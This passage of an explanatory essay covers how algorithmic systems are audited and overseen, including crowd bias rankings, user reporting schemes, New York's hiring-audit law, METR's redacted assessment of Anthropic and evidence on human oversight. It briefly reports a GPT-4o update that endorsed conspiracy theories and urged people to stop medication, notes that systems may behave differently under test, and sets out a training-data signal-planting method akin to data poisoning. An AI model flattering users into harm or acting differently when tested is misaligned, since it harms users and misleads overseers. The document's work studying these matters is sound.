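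The researchers then asked 500 American adults to compare pairs of cases, drawn from 306 of the scenarios, and pick the one that more urgently needed review. The participants made 8,010 choices. On pairs that the researchers used repeatedly to measure agreement, participants chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Still, when the choices were combined, 70 cases stood clearly above or below the rest in priority, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

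The size of the gap between groups influenced these priorities only for political differences. Participants often considered whether a difference seemed believable, and some did not object to familiar stereotypes. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it realistic. In another scenario, every non-binary character made its own name tag instead of taking a printed one, and participants ranked the case 276th of 306.

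Alexander and colleagues recommend using crowd rankings to guide further investigation, not to decide whether a disparity is harmful. They also want auditors to record dissenting views and include members of the groups portrayed in the cases. Otherwise, a majority vote could overlook a harm that only a minority recognises.

### Turning reports into evidence

A complaint on social media can go through all five steps in days if the fault is striking enough. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* to argue that users' experiences can reveal problems that a developer's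 own tests missed.

They also point out that it was unusual because the fault affected many kinds of users, who could easily produce funny or alarming examples of it. A fault that affects a small group and that nobody can show in a popular post may never attract attention. The gap in the hiring screen is an example, since no single rejection email would reveal it.

In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed a more systematic method. An organisation would collect reports about one specific system from the people it affects, combine them over time to find patterns, and act when the patterns met certain conditions. The organisation might be the system's operator, a customer such as a hospital that uses an AI note-taker, or an outside body such as a government agency or charity.

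One model for reporting algorithmic harm is the American system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect without proving that the vaccine caused it. Officials compare the frequency of reports with a baseline and investigate if it is unusually high. Similarly, a charity could collect reports from people who applied to one bank for loans, and might find that the bank turns down financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. The charity could then use the reports to help start a discrimination case.

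Such a system would spare individuals much of the work of attribution and aggregation. An applicant could report a suspicious rejection without knowing whether it was part of a pattern. However, the charity would still need a baseline, such as the number of applicants from each group, which the operator often holds. It would also have to allow for differences in who complains, which are hard for anyone to measure.

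Existing public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news events involving many different systems. Dai and colleagues consider them useful but too broad to show how any one system behaves. They know of no public reporting scheme like the one they propose that is in mainstream use for AI, so the case for one rests on experience in medicine and aviation, and on informal examples such as the complaints about GPT-4o.

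### Influencing a model through its data

Affected people can also influence a model trained on their data by coordinating changes to that data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt et al., 2023) analyses this strategy. For example, freelancers on a job platform might all add the same unusual formatting to their CVs so that the model learns to associate it with a particular skill.

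The method works because the model has few other examples of the signal. If hardly anyone else uses the formatting, the group's CVs dominate what the model learns about it. Hardt and colleagues prove that the success rate S is at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)] × ξ

The terms have the following meanings:

- S is the share of people who would get the desired label from the trained model if they used the signal.
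- α is the group's share of the training data.
- ξ is the largest share of ordinary data that already contains the signal.
- Δ measures how far the desired label trails the most likely label when the signal appears in ordinary data. It is at most 1.
- ε measures how far the model falls short of the best possible one. It is 0 for a perfect learner and must be below 0.5 for the bound to apply.

For a perfect learner and the worst case for the group, where Δ is 1, the formula guarantees a success rate of about 90% if the group supplies 1% of the data and the signal occurs in 0.1% of ordinary data. If the signal occurs in 1% of ordinary data, the guarantee falls to 1%. A small group can therefore have a large influence, but only if it picks a rare signal.

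Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tagged each CV with IT skills. They trained the model more than 2,000 times. The group needed fewer than 100 altered CVs for near-perfect success when it could change both the CVs and the skill labels, and a few hundred when it could change only the CVs. These were experiments on a data set, so no platform had the chance to respond.

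The bound assumes that the operator trains on the altered data as it arrives, that all members follow the same plan, and that they lose little by making the changes. An operator that detects the signal could remove it. The stronger version also requires members to change their own labels, which Hardt and colleagues acknowledge may be burdensome or impossible. For instance, job applicants cannot change the retailer's record of whom it hired.

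In the version without label changes, only people who already have the desired label plant the signal. Successful applicants would therefore have to do work that benefits only later applicants. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), which examines collective action under a privacy technique, connects such campaigns to the older problem of free-riding, in which people benefit from a joint effort without contributing. It also points to later work on how the learning algorithm affects a group's chances of success. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* that any study of such campaigns has to take the algorithm into account.

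Rival groups are another obstacle. *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives bounds in which a group's guarantee of success weakens as a competitor grows relative to it. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that success depends on both the groups' sizes and whether they want the same outcome. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) reports tests with two groups, in which both always succeeded when their aims matched. When their aims conflicted completely, a group with 35% of the combined membership always failed and one with 65% always succeeded.

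*Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that Mendler-Dünner, who co-wrote the original work, has since worked with Baumann to extend the results to the kind of recommendation systems that streaming platforms use. But influencing a model is different from overseeing its operator. A wrongly rejected applicant gets no help from a planted signal unless they know about it. Hardt and colleagues also analyse a strategy that teaches a model to ignore certain information, which is closer to correcting a bias. The methods are technically similar to data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt a model through its training data, and a group with harmful aims could use them too.

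### Cosmetic, unpaid or captured participation

Operators and governments can consult the public without giving it any influence. 顾 and 郭 cite an analysis of 16 national AI strategies, all of which mentioned a role for the public but gave little substantive detail on how people would take part. Rezk and colleagues cite a finding by Kallina and co-authors that organisations involve outsiders in AI development mainly because of commercial priorities. Participants in the search workshops also noticed that being able to see a problem did not mean they could fix it. One compared the filters on offer to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

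These examples show that consultation is often weak, but not that it has to be. Participation has force when the operator must act on it, for example by suspending the system once reports pass an agreed threshold. Dai and colleagues' definition requires that some patterns of reports lead to action. An operator that runs its own scheme could still set the threshold too high or ignore it, so the commitment needs the backing of a contract, a regulator or a court. Research ICT Africa's *African algorithmic governance* also suggests making feedback from users, such as farmers who use agricultural AI, central to official impact assessments.

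A few participants also cannot speak for everyone like them. Cha (2026) warns in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that selecting a few apparently representative people can hide disagreement and favour the more powerful members of a group. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues explicitly include "who should participate as auditors" as a design question. Larger samples help only partly, since participants in the 500-person study still held stereotypes.

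Participation takes work, and the people who do it may not benefit. Participants in a two-and-a-half-hour search workshop received £40, and the Hawai'i educators received $40 gift cards for an hour. The Twitter users tested the cropping system in their own time, while the company got free information about its product. Cha argues that the burden is heaviest for minority users of personalised systems, because they have more errors to correct and may have to reveal more about themselves to explain why an answer is harmful. Payment would make the exchange fairer, but it would not protect these users' privacy, and paid recruits may never have experienced the harm.

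A body that speaks for the community may be captured by the operators if it depends on them. 顾 and 郭 observe that many international industry associations draw their members mainly from rich countries and large technology firms, and so tend to overlook small companies, the general public and developing countries. A reporting scheme run by an operator has a similar conflict of interest, because the operator decides which complaints count as a pattern. An outside administrator would be more independent, but it would need its own funding and a legal right to the operator's data. Without that right, the charity in the lending example could collect hundreds of complaints and still be unable to show that the bank treated one group worse than another.

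## Independent auditors: access, independence and consequences

An audit is a structured examination of a system against a stated standard by someone other than its builders. An auditor with a right to see the bank's files could settle the charity's suspicion without collecting any complaints. A rejected applicant who reports an odd result is not conducting an audit, because they have usually seen only one case and have no standard to compare it with. The vendor's engineers may test the hiring screen more thoroughly than any outsider, but this isn't an audit either, because they are checking their own work and the vendor decides who learns the results. Certification is a decision that a product may carry a label or go on sale. A certifier may rely on an audit, but the auditor's job is to report what the system does and where it falls short.

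An audit can constrain an operator only if the auditor has enough access to find faults and enough independence to report them, and if a bad result has consequences for the operator. New York City's rules on hiring software are a good test of these conditions. The city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), and several groups have since checked how the rules work in practice.

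### New York's hiring law and the impact ratio

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race.

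A ratio of 0.8 is also the boundary of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law. Federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a selection method harms a group. Under Local Law 144, the city specifies how to calculate the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with the law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

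When a tool scores applicants but leaves the cut-off to the employer, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose the retailer's 20,000 applicants are half men and half women, and exactly half of each group scores above the median. The reported impact ratio is 1. But if the retailer forwards only the top 2,000 and 1,400 of those are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, and the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.43. According to Gerchick and colleagues, one of the audits' main weaknesses is that they rely on measures that do not reflect how employers use the tools.

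### Why a missing report proves little

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. That looks like mass disobedience, but the researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law. They call this situation "null compliance", and list seven possible explanations for a missing document:

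- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but keeps the results private to limit its legal risk.
- It sends the notice by email or post, as the law allows.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are breaches and others are perfectly lawful, and an outsider sees the same empty web page in every case.

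The third explanation is the most troublesome because employers largely decide whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The retailer's screen rejects 18,000 people before a recruiter reads their CVs, so the law covers it. A competitor could buy the same software, tell its recruiters to weigh the score no more heavily than work experience, and lawfully publish nothing. Applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that the law does not apply.

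Later searches found more reports, though still few. Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116 in 44 reports. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but not all such software scores people, so the two percentages do not give a rate of noncompliance either.

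A team of six spent hundreds of hours on the search because, as far as they knew, the city kept no public register. Employers also tended to post each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy, so they had to leave it out of their data. Job seekers are unlikely to be so persistent, yet the law depends heavily on them. According to Wright and colleagues, the law is meant to give applicants the information to avoid biased tools, which gives employers a reason to choose fairer ones. Employers must tell applicants how to request a different selection process, but need not provide one unless another law requires it.

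### How much the auditor can see

An auditor needs very little access to calculate an impact ratio, only a list of who applied, who advanced, and each person's sex and race. Even this list is often incomplete, because many applicants decline to give their sex or race. Suppose an audit covers 100 men, of whom 50 advance, and 100 women, of whom 45 advance. The impact ratio for women is 0.9. If another 40 applicants who left the question blank were all women, and 10 of them advanced, the true ratio would be 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule. They also criticise audits that combine data without making clear how, or that use "test data" in ways that reveal little about the employer's real applicants.

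The employer may be unable to supply anything better. Most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor the auditor it hires can usually inspect the vendor's software or training data. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere.

Auditors distinguish black-box access, which lets them only query a system, from white-box access, which lets them inspect its code, parameters or data. A black-box auditor of the hiring screen could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name and compare the scores. This would reveal a preference for men's names, but probably not the misread dates, unless the auditor also varied the date format. A white-box auditor could find that error by reading the code that handles dates.

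Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that queries alone are not enough to audit high-stakes systems. With access to a model's parameters, auditors can calculate which inputs are most likely to make it fail, instead of guessing. They can also study how it reaches an output, and retrain a copy to check for harmful abilities that queries did not reveal. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to documents, training methods and the developer's own test results. For the hiring screen, auditors might learn from such documents that the vendor trained it on managers' ratings, which they could not establish by submitting test CVs.

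Operators object that deep access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work through restricted interfaces or on the company's premises, under legal agreements, much as auditors do in other industries. They argue from known techniques and do not compare audits of the same system at different levels of access, so their paper is better evidence of what auditors could find with more access than of how often they would find it. A system may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use, which is a problem at every level of access.

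Auditors can study a platform without its operator's cooperation by creating automated accounts, often called sock puppets, that behave like particular kinds of user, and recording what the platform shows them. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues used 100,000 such accounts in a 2023 study of YouTube's recommendations. Accounts with a political leaning received more videos that matched it, but the recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts kept watching. Because the researchers controlled what each account watched, they could separate the algorithm's effect from users' own choices, but they could not tell how many real people would have clicked on the same videos. European Union law gives approved researchers a right to some data from large platforms, which may help to answer that question.

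### What METR could see inside Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, recently received much wider access than any New York auditor. The AI company Anthropic invited it to examine whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research. Faster development affects safety because it leaves less time to find and correct dangerous behaviour. METR's staff worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

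METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR's team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's main analysis of test scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions produced results from 1.1 to 2.9.

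The access mattered most where Anthropic had written two versions of the same report. According to Brinsa, the public version, released in August, stated that AI had less than doubled the speed of the company's research. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to a doubling. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

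METR had extensive access of the kind Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box. It did not test the unreleased models and, Brinsa notes, had not asked to. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material that METR saw but could not describe. METR could still state its main conclusions and identify where they depended on redacted evidence.

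Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious argument, since a faster race between companies is one of the dangers the assessment was meant to examine, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because the details are commercially valuable. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made both points in defending the redactions and acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Even if the evidence stays unpublished, a second evaluator or a regulator could examine it in confidence and report whether METR's conclusions follow.

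### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to please it. Gerchick and colleagues describe a concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or model version that gives the most flattering figures. They also cite interviews by Groves and co-authors, in which firms that perform these audits worried that the law leaves enough room for interpretation to let dishonest auditors do this.

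The European Union's Digital Services Act is stricter. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year, at their own expense. An auditing firm may not have provided the platform with other services related to the matters it audits in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the following 12. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the platform still chooses its auditor, so a firm known to be strict may lose business to a more lenient one.

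METR avoids part of this problem by relying on donations and taking no payment from the companies it assesses, although companies give it free use of their models. It can still depend on companies in other ways. Bot Mutiny reports that a member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

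So far, this has not stopped METR from publishing criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised, among other things, the use of a staff survey with a small sample. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR is only one nonprofit, so its conduct is limited evidence about evaluators in general, particularly those that need the fees.

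The terms of publication can matter as much as the source of funds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote a separate review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole document. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers could know this only because Anthropic let them publish, since a veto would have left no document in which to report it.

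Anthropic has since given up the power to redact any non-public information in assessments by a team of six METR researchers, who have company laptops and office space. Under the new terms, it may demand redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and the design of its models, and METR may publicly judge whether a redaction was justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, "Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"). The November assessment began two months before the announcement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess.

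Сизов also reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but bank inspectors have legal powers, and a bank cannot end an inspection because it dislikes the findings. Anthropic admits METR voluntarily.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" advanced AI is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. New York auditors, by contrast, have an agreed measurement, which is one selection rate divided by another. Without one, evaluators have to use judgement, and redactions do more damage because they prevent readers from repeating the reasoning.

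### Whether publicity changes a product

Publicity alone can be a strong enough consequence. The classic evidence is *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a follow-up to an earlier audit called *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru had tested commercial software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, and named the three companies that sold it. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* repeated the test on the companies' updated products and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

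| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within months, and their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The two unnamed companies performed about as badly as the named ones had before the publicity, so it is unlikely that the whole industry was improving at the same speed anyway. But two companies are a small comparison group, nobody had tested earlier versions of their products, and the named companies may have already been working on improvements. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors would use, so the lower error rates may overstate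 how much the products improved for people not in those photographs.

Like the complaints about GPT-4o, the case was unusually well suited to publicity because the fault was large and easy to understand. Engineers could also reduce the fault by improving the model, and the companies' customers could compare products.

More recent experience is mixed. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February report, and still found that the August report understated the pace of acceleration. The August report might have read differently without the earlier criticism, but naming a weakness did not ensure that the company corrected it. Counting published audits also cannot show how New York's law has affected discrimination. Wright and colleagues conclude that null compliance makes it impossible to tell whether discrimination in hiring has risen or fallen since the law took effect.

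### Penalties and the regulator behind them

Under New York's Local Law 144, employers can be fined for failing to obtain or publish an audit, but not for a bad result. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days), although the law is unclear on whether each applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation.

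An employer could therefore lose more by publishing its audit than by withholding it. A published low impact ratio could help rejected applicants or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the city's fines. This risk may partly explain why the published results look so good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample exceeded 0.8. Employers with worse figures may have decided that the law did not apply to them, or kept their audits private.

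The threat of a fine also depends on someone detecting the breach. Applicants cannot sue under the law. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection acts on complaints, and in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* it invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. But employers that skip the audit may also fail to send applicants the notice that would prompt a complaint.

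In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary for its clients, reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. They also placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

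A full investigation might clear some of the 17 potential breaches. But the two reviews used the same documents, so better access cannot explain the difference. DLA Piper attributes the difference partly to the department's failure to follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These would give its staff evidence beyond the documents that employers choose to publish.

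Lawmakers can instead penalize the harm itself. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice of it. An Illinois employer cannot answer a charge of discrimination by showing that it published a report. But the applicant or the state has to prove discrimination, and without compulsory audits they may lack the figures to do it, so the two approaches would work better together. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

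The Digital Services Act connects the audit to a regulator more directly. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor adds recommendations, and the platform has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out or why it will not. The European Commission can fine a platform that breaches its obligations up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, over a thousand times the maximum that Wright and colleagues calculated for New York.

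Platforms may remove confidential information from the audit reports they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, so the public may miss important evidence. But platforms must send the complete reports to the Commission and the national regulator and explain each removal, so an authority that can punish the platform is able to read all the evidence.

The main weakness of the European audits is that their standard is hard to apply consistently. Platforms must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. An auditor can easily check that a platform wrote the assessment, but judging whether its measures were effective requires deciding how much harm is acceptable and what else the platform could have done, and competent auditors could disagree. A platform can also reject a recommendation if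 it gives reasons, and then only the Commission can force it to change.

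## Controllability: who can stop or change a system

An audit can show that a system is doing harm, but somebody then has to stop or change it. Controllability depends on who has control, what they can change, how quickly the change takes effect, and what they know when they decide. The retailer's personnel manager noticed the hiring screen was going wrong but had no power to correct it.

Perrier (2021), in *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability*, takes a stricter test from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines. The test is whether any available control can bring a system to the desired state. A manager with only an off switch can prevent further harm from the screen but cannot make it read dates correctly. Perrier also asks which controls are ethically acceptable, since people can abuse the power to steer a system.

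Controllability differs from predictability, which is the ability to foresee what a system will do. The American visa lottery is unpredictable by design, yet officials can cancel a draw and run it again. Controllability also differs from contestability, which lets an affected person challenge a decision and have somebody reconsider it. A successful challenge may reverse one rejection while the screening system continues to misread other applicants' dates. Accountability means that somebody has to answer for the outcome, usually afterwards, and an organisation can hold people accountable for a system they cannot change.

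### Stopping, staging and undoing

Engineers can build several kinds of control into a system, and each has a characteristic gap.

| Control | On the hiring screen | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop function | The manager suspends all scoring | Somebody has to sort 20,000 applications another way |
| Override | A recruiter reverses one rejection | The screen repeats the mistake on the next CV |
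| Staged release | The vendor tries an update on a tenth of applications first | A rare fault may not show up in the trial |
| Rollback | The vendor restores the previous version | People already rejected stay rejected |
| User setting | An applicant asks for a recruiter to read her CV instead | It helps only people who find it and use it |

A stop function is of little use without a fallback. If the retailer has replaced recruiting staff with the screen, the manager may leave a faulty screen running because the alternative is to hire nobody. Similarly, rollback requires the vendor to keep the old version working.

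Speed matters because harm builds up until somebody acts. The number of people harmed is roughly

H = r × e × (d + a)

where r is the number of decisions a day, e is the share that go wrong, d is the number of days before anyone notices, and a is the number of further days before the change takes effect. Suppose the screen handles 1,000 applications a day and the date error spoils 5% of them. If the manager notices after 7 days and the vendor needs another 10, the error harms 850 people. With a working off switch, the figure falls to 350. If the vendor had first tried the update on a tenth of applications, it would be 85 even with the ten-day delay, although a fault that affects fewer people may take longer to notice.

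### Does a person in the loop have control?

Lawmakers often rely on a person who can override the system. The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. For high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, the EU's AI Act also requires developers to design systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

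A person overseeing a system has real control only if they notice its error, know the right answer better than the system does, have time to act, and are free to disagree. Time is the easiest of these conditions to check. A recruiter who spent one minute on each of a screening system's 18,000 rejections would need 300 hours. In the first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, in 2018, the car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before impact, according to The Parliament Magazine.

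*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found that they rarely cited evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Some restrict only decisions made entirely by machine, so an agency can avoid the restrictions by having an employee approve every output. Others stress that officials may use their own judgement. Seven require "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven defines the word precisely, but they suggest that the overseer should be able to override the system, understand it and avoid depending on it.

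The evidence Green reviews suggests that people often override systems at the wrong moments. London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches correct as actually were. American judges, by contrast, frequently rejected algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations do not reliably help, and in some studies they made people trust wrong recommendations more. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors of a tool that scores the risk of neglect.

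Green also objects that human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when the decision is wrong. The managers who chose the algorithm escape scrutiny, while a relatively powerless employee becomes accountable for it.

### When a second opinion makes things worse

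The largest body of evidence on whether people know better than an AI system comes from experiments that compare a person alone, the system alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

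On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One research team used the same experimental design to test equally accurate AI systems on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people advised by the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people advised by it 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

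The arithmetic of overriding helps to explain why even a careful reviewer can do damage. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The combined error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

so the reviewer reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. Suppose the hiring screen is right about 19,000 of 20,000 applications, and a recruiter checks them all and corrects 600 of the 1,000 mistakes. She still makes the overall result worse if she also reverses more than 600 correct decisions, which is only about 3% of them. The more accurate the system, the fewer mistaken overrides the reviewer can afford.

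This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, as do experiments that score average accuracy. If failing to correct a mistake did ten times as much harm as reversing a correct decision, the recruiter could make nearly 6,000 mistaken reversals and still do more good than harm. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence against using a person to prevent rare disasters than against using one to second-guess routine decisions.

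Even with newer AI, people and AI working together still do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse experiments with generative AI, and its October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Although the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, both findings match their earlier analysis of an almost entirely different set of studies.

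The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, though those experiments may have differed in other ways that explain the improvement. In the hiring case, the screen could check licences and dates while recruiters judged whether unusual experience was relevant. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, similarly concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

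Overseers might also improve with practice if they learned which of their decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the data from the 2024 study and found that only 10 of its 74 papers included conditions that gave participants such feedback. None tested the effect of giving or withholding it. Like most of those participants, a recruiter lacks much of this feedback, because she never learns how the people she rejected would have performed.

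### Overseers who know that the system is biased

An overseer may notice a fault and still fail to correct it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". They added up numbers against the clock and decided how much borrowed money to pay back, which gave the researchers a real measure of how well each would do as an employee or a borrower.

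The professionals then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first had no AI advice, the second had advice from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality, and the third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many points each applicant gained or lost for sex and nationality.

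The warning made no measurable difference to how closely participants followed the advice. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the biased one. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Without a model's advice, participants favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the biased model, participants' choices disfavoured women and Italians.

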